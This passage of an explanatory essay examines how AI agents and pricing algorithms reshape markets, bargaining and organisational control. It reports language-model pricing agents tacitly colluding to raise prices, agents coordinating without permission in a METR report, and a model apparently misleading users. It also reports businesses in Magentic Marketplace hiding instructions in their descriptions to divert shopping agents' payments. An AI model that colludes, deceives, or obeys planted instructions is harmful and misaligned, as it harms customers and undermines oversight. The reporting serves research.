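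The pause came too late to protect the stock market. Some traders profit from gaps between the prices of futures and shares, so when futures fell they sold shares. Many firms had programmed their software to stop trading if prices moved too far. This rule was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. The remaining offers included placeholders at absurd prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

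Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading in the E-Mini on the day of the crash with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This counts against the idea that their software reacted abnormally. It fits the idea of coupling, since trading that was harmless on Wednesday could help to spread a crash on Thursday. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

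In 2015 American prosecutors charged one participant, the London trader Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders by using software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but his method worked only because other people's software reacted to the orders his software placed.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

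Slightly inflated prices are harder to notice than a crash, and customers may never realize they are paying too much. In most countries, it is illegal for managers of rival companies to agree to keep prices high. Pricing software might keep prices high without any agreement, and competition law mostly applies to agreements.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged last time. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price, and later profits count for less. After every round, the seller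 updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is how much the seller learns from one round (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ is the weight it gives the next round's profit relative to this one's (0.95). The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on.

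Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level, at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing its price alone, and 100% is what a monopoly would earn. Across a wide range of settings, profits with two sellers settled between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, profits were 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. In laboratory experiments, human sellers often keep prices high when there are two of them, but less often when there are three or four.

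To check whether high profits just meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the old high price, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the seller that had cut its price first lost more from this short price war than it had gained from the cut. When the programs put little weight on the future (δ = 0.35), profits fell to 16% on the scale, as they should if the threat of a price war keeps prices high. The two lenders who each keep human review as long as the other does are in the same position, except that if one drops it, the other drops it for good.

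The main objection is that this takes far too long. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, so shops that changed their prices every hour would need 97 years. But prices start to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first, though real competitors might behave differently from simulated ones.

Learning software doesn't always push prices up, and the result also depends on the algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in all 28 combinations. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. The sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest seller got every customer, which makes undercutting more tempting than in Calvano and colleagues' market, where some customers prefer one product to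 the other.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its price more often each day or responding faster to its rivals. They counted a station as having adopted the software if it changed in at least two such ways within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

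*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reports that adopting pricing software raised a fuel station's margin by about 15%. The margin is the gap between a station's price and its costs. Where two or three stations competed and all of them adopted the software, margins rose by almost 40% compared with places where none did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, that is about 3 cents more. Margins didn't rise if only some of the competitors adopted it, or if a station had no local competitors. The software was therefore probably doing more than predicting demand better, since that would also help a station with no competitors. Where every station used the software, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, which gives the rival less reason to make one.

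The study had to infer which stations used the software, and this is its weakest point. Stations that buy the software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether any one of them would adopt it. But a brand rolling out new software may be changing its pricing strategy at the same time. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same program, which might itself explain the result, or different programs that had adapted to each other.

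The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, because they can set prices without learning the market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing firms. The instructions were to maximise long-term profit, and didn't mention cooperation, price wars or that the competitor was a machine. The models could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

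Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on pricing. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. When they instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The first version also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning, which may partly explain the difference. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

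Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter just as much. Models that set a price every round after reading the raw record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, kept prices high even when the cheapest seller got every customer. In another version, the model received only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set the probabilities of charging different prices. When both sellers used this version, prices moved towards the competitive level. A manager who picks the first version might think she has made a purely technical decision, but regulators may not accept that as an excuse. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

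These experiments all used simulated customers and few sellers, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is in real markets. The losses were also of a different kind from those in the flash crash. The sellers' owners got the higher profits they had asked for, while customers, who had no agent acting for them in the market, lost out.

### When customers have agents too

Customers might resist more if they had agents of their own. Few people would phone 50 restaurants to compare them, but an agent could. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested how well this would work in a simulated market. In its larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay.

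Each customer wanted particular items at a low price, along with one or two extras. One wanted a plate of crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. So if the flautas averaged $11, a customer who paid $10 for them would be $12 better off if the restaurant had both extras, and $10 worse off if it had no live music. Search results didn't fully show the menus and extras, so agents had to ask.

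When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, the leading models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking the extras. This is a gain for customers, because the agents found out things that most people wouldn't bother to ask about.

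When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

The models also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was as low as 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from faster software than from better food. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect it helps explain why customers did worse when their agents had more options.

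Some businesses tried to cheat by inventing awards, claiming that their competitors had given people food poisoning, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. If most customers used the same one of these vulnerable models, a single trick could work on nearly all of those customers.

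All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Developers could also tell an agent to wait for several offers before it chooses. But every model tested, including those from competing companies, favoured the first offer, so customers who use different models may still share the same weakness. The agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next, so the experiment can't show whether businesses would have competed to answer first. It also didn't involve real goods, unlike Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded on people's behalf.

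### Sealed and permeable economies

How much harm such a market can do depends partly on how it is connected to the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents in two ways. An economy may be planned, meaning that someone built it for a purpose, or it may arise by accident as people adopt agents. It may also be sealed off from the human economy or permeable, meaning that events in one can affect the other. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

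| | Sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A simulated market such as Magentic Marketplace | A supervised trial in which agents trade for real customers |
| **Accidental** | Agents trade credits that nobody has found a way to exchange for money | Companies release agents separately, and the agents start buying from each other with real money |

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the world is heading for an economy of agents that nobody planned and that is open to the human economy. A flash crash among agents could then damage the businesses and savings of people who had never used one. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its agents couldn't spend real money on things like hotel bookings. The researchers suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

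No single actor controls how permeable the economy is. A travel company that gives its agents access to its bank account gets faster bookings, while most of the added risk of a wider crisis falls on others. Its competitors have the same incentive, so they face the same dilemma as the lenders. Barriers can also fail after everyone has agreed to them. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated without permission.

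Planning an economy doesn't guarantee collective control over it. A company could carefully design an agent market, seal it off from the wider economy, and still write all the rules in its own favour.

### Why the damage has been limited so far

Automation has improved markets in many ways, and the people it replaced weren't always on the customer's side. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that human dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which is a cost to investors, at 25 cents or more. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for a few shares at a time, so Terrence Hendershott and two colleagues could compare shares that had changed with those that hadn't. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the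 gap for large companies' shares.

The failures have also been brief or contained. Most shares had recovered from the flash crash by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Knight Capital's losses fell mainly on its own shareholders. The sellers of the fly textbook lowered its price after someone noticed the problem.

People limited the damage in the stock market partly because exchanges can stop trading, keep records of every order, and cancel share sales afterwards. A regulator, the SEC, also has power over the rules. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The US Equity Markets* (2022) made 26 recommendations for improving American share trading and noted that the SEC could adopt all but three without a new law.

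Tool-using AI agents often work without such protections. An agent may send emails, hire contractors and change software on systems that belong to different companies, and no exchange can pause or undo all of these actions. Similar safeguards are possible for agents, but the good record of financial markets isn't evidence that agents will be safe without them.

Pauses also don't help when prices stay slightly too high, because nothing triggers one. The futures exchange's software detected the flash crash within minutes. But economists had to study the records of thousands of German petrol stations to find signs that drivers were paying more, and they still don't know for certain which stations used pricing software.

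## How AI could let one person do and negotiate more

AI agents might let each person achieve far more alone, and let large groups strike bargains that are now too much trouble to arrange. But an agent can also produce a result for someone without making them any more capable.

### Amplifying a person or replacing her

A tool amplifies a person, instead of replacing her, if she sets the goal, can understand and revise the work, and gets an outcome that depends on her choices. A photographer whose camera sets the focus and exposure meets all three conditions. She decides what to photograph, she can see that a picture is too dark and take another, and a different photographer would take different pictures. A shopkeeper whose software writes and posts her advertisements while she clicks "approve" fails the last condition. She set the goal of selling more, but any other shopkeeper would have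 ended up with the same advertisements.

All of this is a matter of degree. The photographer has to notice the faults that matter to her and be able to correct them, but she doesn't have to understand the camera's electronics.

### One mathematician and 17 million lines of code

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

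Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two different lines of thought that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and counted tens of moments when Claude's suggestions amazed him.

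Alpöge clearly set the goal, and the outcome likely depended on his choices too. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the AI couldn't have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An attempt by Anthropic's staff in August gives his view some support. They asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It failed, but it made significant progress on a related problem, offered to write a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. The people involved contributed little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Almost anyone could have typed that request, and Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product, so this was hardly a case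 of amplification.

The comparison is imperfect because AI was improving quickly between August and November. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At that pace, someone else might have proved the hypothesis fairly soon without Alpöge. His choices may have affected when and how it was proved more than whether it was proved at all.

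Alpöge's understanding of the work is the weakest part of the case. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no person had read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A written version ran to about 60,000 pages, Alpöge said, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He also said he would bet that most of it was unnecessary. He was apparently right, because a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version with his own computer checks.

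The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. That describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Because Lean had checked the proof, Alpöge could know the result was right without following every step, which gave him control at a higher level. Most work has no such checker. Marcus points out that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. A lawyer who received a 60,000-page contract from her AI agent would have no program to check that it was sound.

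So Claude amplified Alpöge's choice of problem and approach, and near the end it replaced much of his reasoning. His account may be generous to Claude, since his employer sells it, but the unread code supports him on that point. He also had resources few people have. The pseudonymous blog Grey Enlightenment, in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), argues that the proof took far more computing power than an ordinary subscriber can get, although Alpöge hadn't disclosed how much he used.

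### What individuals and small teams get done

Other feats by one or two people have been nearly as striking. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in mathematics, after a friend suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in February 2026 that he had set 16 copies of Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could handle the core of the Linux operating system.

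Carlini put most of his effort into writing tests that showed the agents when they had gone wrong, so he was steering the project even though they wrote the code. The compiler they built produced slow programs, and towards the end new features often broke old ones.

Feats like these don't show what a typical person gains, because people seldom announce their failures. Randomized trials are better for that. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better than individuals without AI did. Against the same baseline, individuals with AI did 0.37 better and pairs with AI 0.39 better. So one person with a chatbot could match two people without one, at least in a one-day exercise where nobody had to make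 or sell the product.

AI slowed programmers down in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, so people can evidently feel that AI is helping them do more when it isn't.

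In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the real gain may have been larger.

The benefit also depends on who uses the AI. In an earlier trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with much harder problems. The adviser used an old model, and today's models would probably do better. But an owner who can't tell good advice from bad still can't revise it, and being able to revise it is one of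 the conditions for amplification.

### The price of clean air

No single person can produce clean air for a city, however good her AI agent is. She needs an agreement with whoever is polluting it, and usually with her neighbours too. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained when such agreements are possible. According to the theorem later named after him, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain to reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. The rights still determine who pays whom. Coase himself stressed that bargaining always involves transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a deal and enforcing it.

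Suppose 10,000 residents each value clean air at $30, and a factory with a legal right to pollute gains $200,000 by doing so. Clean air is worth $300,000 to the residents together, so a deal in which they pay the factory to stop could create $100,000 of value, minus transaction costs.

| Transaction cost per resident | Total transaction costs | What a deal leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500,000 | A loss of $400,000 |
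| $10 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| $1 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

If negotiating costs each resident $50, no deal is worth making, and the factory keeps polluting even though the harm to residents exceeds its gain. If negotiating costs $1, each resident could pay the factory $24.50 and still be $4.50 better off after that cost. The factory would receive $245,000 for giving up $200,000, so the two sides would split the $90,000 net gain equally.

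If the residents instead have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $300,000 for permission to pollute, which is worth only $200,000 to it, so the air stays clean without any negotiation. The air is therefore clean under either law when bargaining is easy, but only under this one when bargaining is hard.

If residents valued clean air at only $15 each, a government ban on the pollution would cost more than it was worth. Officials would find it hard to learn which figure is right, because residents who don't have to pay for a ban have good reason to exaggerate how much they value clean air.

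### Agents that bargain for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes using AI to cut these costs. Each person would have an AI agent that learned what she wanted and negotiated for her all day. It might take into account that she can stand loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her journey. Krier thinks negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees could cost pennies.

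His agents would put prices on harms that people now suffer without compensation. If a child has asthma, her family's agent would ask a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery truck's agent would then decide whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. If a woman in labour needed to get to hospital, the other agents would immediately drop their prices to let her through.

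Agents could also form coalitions. Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions and faces 10,000 residents whose agents have agreed on a single price almost instantly. He compares such a coalition to a union. It would matter most to poor people, who suffer from pollution partly because they are hard to organise.

Krier would keep the state to enforce the contracts, define everyone's rights and forbid acts too dangerous to have a price, such as making a pathogen. He also wants people to settle some questions by votes of equal weight instead of by payment. Agents would handle the many small conflicts that governments now settle with blunt rules or ignore.

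### People who prefer advice

Such a system needs people to let agents bargain for them, and many may not want to. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew what they were worth to her, but not to the others. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, it suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move she had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for her, and she couldn't veto it. She could also play without the AI's help.

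| | Change in the group's gains, compared with no AI | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisor** | +0.6 points | 44% |
| **Coach** | +2.6 points | 15% |
| **Delegate** | +8.4 points | 19% |

The points are percentages of the most a group could have gained by trading perfectly. Groups without AI had achieved about 54% of that maximum. The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI.

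Only the delegate seems to have helped, and even that result is uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance of a gain this large, or 10% after correcting for the three kinds of help Zhu and colleagues tested. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. In simulations where the agent made every move, groups achieved 59.5%, compared with roughly 62% for the groups that used the delegate for about half of their proposals. People and agents may have complemented each other, but chance may well have inflated the gain.

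Zhu and colleagues think the advisor failed to help because people weakened its advice. Players changed 29% of the offers it suggested, usually to something more cautious. Players with a coach kept their first decision on an offer 96% of the time. But accepted offers made with the advisor's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, 3.20 against 3.29 on the game's scale. The gap was much larger for offers that people made by themselves, which created 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games, possibly because better players chose to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. Waiting for the model took about ten of the 60 seconds in each turn, leaving people less time to use the advisor or coach.

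The preference for the advisor makes sense under the test for amplification, because players could revise the advisor's moves but not the delegate's. One player liked still having "full control". The game counted only money, so a player who preferred an even swap because it seemed fair was scored as having gained less. Players didn't know when the others were using AI, and might have been warier of its offers if they had.

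### Barter among many agents

Bargaining on Krier's scale would also require large numbers of agents to find deals with one another. The economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan tested this with a simple barter economy. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. It could take one action per round, such as proposing a swap, and it succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

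Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Barter gets harder as a market grows because both sides have to want what the other has. If agent A wants agent B's good and wants are random, the chance that B also wants A's good is one in seven with eight agents and one in eleven with twelve. If B wants something else, they need a chain of swaps through other agents.

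Imas and Krishnan then tried several remedies. A central planner that could see what everyone had and wanted helped only slightly. Letting the agents give each other IOUs didn't help much either. The agents could explain why money would be useful, but they never used the IOUs as money. When Imas and Krishnan gave them an exchange where they could buy and sell for money, every agent got what it wanted.

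The planner's failure is stronger evidence of the models' limits than of any limit to planning. The exchange satisfied everyone, so a solution existed, and a short conventional program could have found it by following each agent to the owner of the good it wanted until the chain formed a loop. Newer models might write that program themselves. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that clever agents will build the institutions they need, since someone had to set up the exchange for them. Krier's agents would also need an exchange, along with ways to identify each other and enforce payment.

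### Holdouts and people who hide what they want

Easy communication doesn't stop people from bargaining selfishly. Suppose a developer needs the consent of 100 homeowners, each of whom would accept $1,000, for a project worth $300,000 to him. Once 99 have signed, the last can demand almost $200,000. If several homeowners wait to be last, the project fails.

Krier's answer is a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately tells the software the least she would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same payment, so a homeowner gains little by exaggerating and may prevent the deal. He would also tax people on the price they name. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who said her consent was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

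This would discourage bluffing, but it doesn't settle what happens to a homeowner who really does need $5,000. If she can refuse, so can holdouts, but if the club can overrule her, the club is no longer voluntary in the way Krier intends. The tax would also hurt someone who loves her home but has little cash.

Residents are tempted to understate how much clean air is worth to them, because those who pay nothing breathe the same air as everyone else. If all 10,000 residents say it is worth $15 to each of them when it is really worth $30, their agents can offer the factory only $150,000, and it keeps polluting.

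Better bargaining can't fully solve this. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know what a good is worth to themselves but not to the other, and either might value it more. They proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if taking part is voluntary, no outsider subsidises it, and both sides say whatever serves them best. The seller has reason to ask for somewhat more than the least she would accept, and the buyer to offer somewhat less than the most he would pay, so they sometimes miss a deal that would have helped them both.

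If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, even the best such procedure lets them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Faster agents wouldn't reduce this loss, because the calculation already assumes that bargaining takes no time or effort.

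The loss shrinks as more buyers and sellers join a market for ordinary goods, but it grows with the size of the group when everyone shares the good. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that in a large enough group, voluntary agreements to pay for a shared good may almost never succeed, even when it is worth the cost. Each person's answer hardly affects whether the group gets the good, so she has little reason to admit how much she values it.

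A council could make payment compulsory by charging every resident $21, enough to pay the factory $200,000 and cover costs of $1 a head. Residents who valued clean air at less than $21 would lose out. Agents could still help by telling the council roughly what people want. This fits Krier's mixture of markets and government, but it gives voluntary bargaining a smaller role than his coalition of 10,000 suggests.

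### Bargaining power that follows wealth

People can offer only what they can afford. Suppose the residents are so poor that none could pay more than $15 for clean air, though none would accept less than $30 to put up with smoke. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents can offer it at most $150,000 to stop, so it keeps polluting. If the residents have the right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $300,000 to continue, so it stops. The simple version of Coase's theorem fails here, because who holds the right determines the outcome even when bargaining costs nothing.

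Krier accepts this. He calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and let democratic governments change it. He also suggests that the state could give everyone an equal allowance of computing power, or a basic agent, as it gives defendants a lawyer. The basic agent would protect a poor resident from being outwitted, unless her opponents could buy a much better one. But it wouldn't give her more money to bargain with, so a legal right to clean air would probably help her more than the agent would.

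### Agents that misread their principals

Krier admits that an agent will never understand its principal perfectly. He relies mainly on competition to address this, since people can leave an agent that serves them badly. That should work for obvious mistakes, such as repeatedly booking the wrong restaurant, but it works less well for mistakes that people don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to approve of conversations in which Claude had apparently misled them.

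In a coalition, independent mistakes would mostly cancel out. If half the agents estimate their principals' value at $20 and half at $40, the total is still $300,000. But if all the residents use the same model and it estimates everyone's value at $18, the total is $180,000 and the deal fails, with no way for any resident to see why. Zhu and colleagues' game couldn't test for this, because both the players and the agents knew exactly what each chip was worth.

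### Rulers who can't bind themselves

The residents can sue a factory that takes their money and keeps polluting, but they have no such remedy against a government that takes their money and then changes the law. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that Coase's theorem has no political version because nobody can force a ruler to keep promises, so bargains that would benefit both sides don't happen.

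In reply, Krier says that public records of every bargain would make theft and bribery more visible and therefore riskier. He would also use AI to audit public spending and look for corruption. This could help where voters and courts can punish what an audit uncovers, but a ruler who doesn't depend on either can ignore the audit or switch it off. Making bargaining easier therefore works best where people already have some collective control over their government.

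### Things people don't want to sell

Many people dislike putting a price on everything, and this can lead them to reject a deal that would leave them richer. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25%. Many residents had apparently been willing to accept the site out of duty but not in exchange for money. An AI agent that assumed they simply wanted more money would have misjudged them.

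Some of Krier's examples could provoke a similar reaction. In one, a health insurer's agent looks at what someone eats and offers her a lower premium if her agent discourages her from buying sugary food. Krier stresses that she is free to refuse, but she would lose the discount if she did, and she may not want her insurer looking at her meals at all. A reader of his essay added that some of the trouble Krier wants to remove is useful. A job application that takes effort shows that the applicant is interested, but employers learn much less from applications if agents can send thousands of them.

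Krier responds to people who dislike prices by saying that a community can decide matters such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes, with AI agents only helping people deliberate. That would probably satisfy many of them. But someone still has to choose which questions go to a vote and which go to the highest bidder, and leaving that choice to bargaining would give the rich an advantage from the start.

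## Whether AI concentrates or spreads the power to decide

A café manager can bargain with suppliers only if she is allowed to choose them. Hayek thought an economy had to leave such decisions to people on the spot, because only they had the knowledge to make them. AI can now collect much of that knowledge for a head office, which could then decide for every café in a chain. But it can also give a manager expertise that only head offices used to have.

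### When a head office does better

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model with a head office and two local managers, each running, for example, a café. Each manager can put effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes, and the head office can put effort into its own part of the business. No contract can specify all this effort in advance, so the three bargain over the profits afterwards. A manager who owns her café can threaten to carry on without the head office. This gets her a larger share of what her effort produces, so she puts in more effort.

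The model divides the profits using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. The managers can't work together without the head office. As a result, half of a manager's reward for extra effort depends on what the effort is worth if she works alone, a sixth on what it is worth if she works only with the head office, and a third on what it is worth when all three work together.

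Suppose first that a manager's knowledge stays in her head. Owning her café doesn't strengthen the head office's position, because it can't run the café without her. But it weakens her position, because she can no longer carry on alone. Under local ownership, managers therefore try harder and the head office tries no less, so the business earns more in total.

Suppose AI can pass on the manager's knowledge by learning from her sales records and her customers' orders. The head office could then direct both cafés together, and the result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the value of extra effort when the head office directs both cafés, divided by its value when the head office directs only one. The manager's autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could still produce in her own café without the head office.

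The table shows the parts of the reward that a manager who works with the head office in one café gets for some extra effort, counting the value of that effort as 1. It leaves out the part for all three working together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés.

| Owner of the cafés | From working with the head office | From working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managers** | 1/6 | α/2 | (1 + 3α)/6 |
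| **Head office** | λ/6 | 0 | λ/6 |

Central ownership always gives the head office more reason to make an effort, and it gives the managers more reason too if the coordination gain, λ, is greater than 1 + 3α. Above this threshold, the business therefore earns more under central ownership. If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. Her reward is then 0.27 if she owns the café. Under central ownership, it is 0.30 with a coordination gain of 1.8 but 0.22 with a gain of 1.3, so in the second case she makes less effort than she would as an owner. The business could still earn more under central ownership in that case if the head office's extra effort made up for the loss.

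The head office must also be able to use all this information. If there are N similar cafés and it can direct only K of them, the threshold becomes (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 1.2 if the head office can direct all of them, 2.4 if it can direct 50, and 12 if it can direct ten. AI favours central ownership here by raising K, which lowers the threshold.

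The model shows which arrangement earns the most in total and assumes that the parties agree to adopt it, but the managers don't necessarily end up better off. α can also change. If AI did a manager's accounts, planned her menu and negotiated with her suppliers, it might raise α from 0.2 to 0.5, which would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that managers could gain from the head office's knowledge in this way, but expect central control to win wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. The model can't show whether AI will raise α or K faster.

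### From cookies to supermarkets

Some firms centralised decisions long before generative AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and headquarters staff came to decide exactly what each store would stock.

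Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

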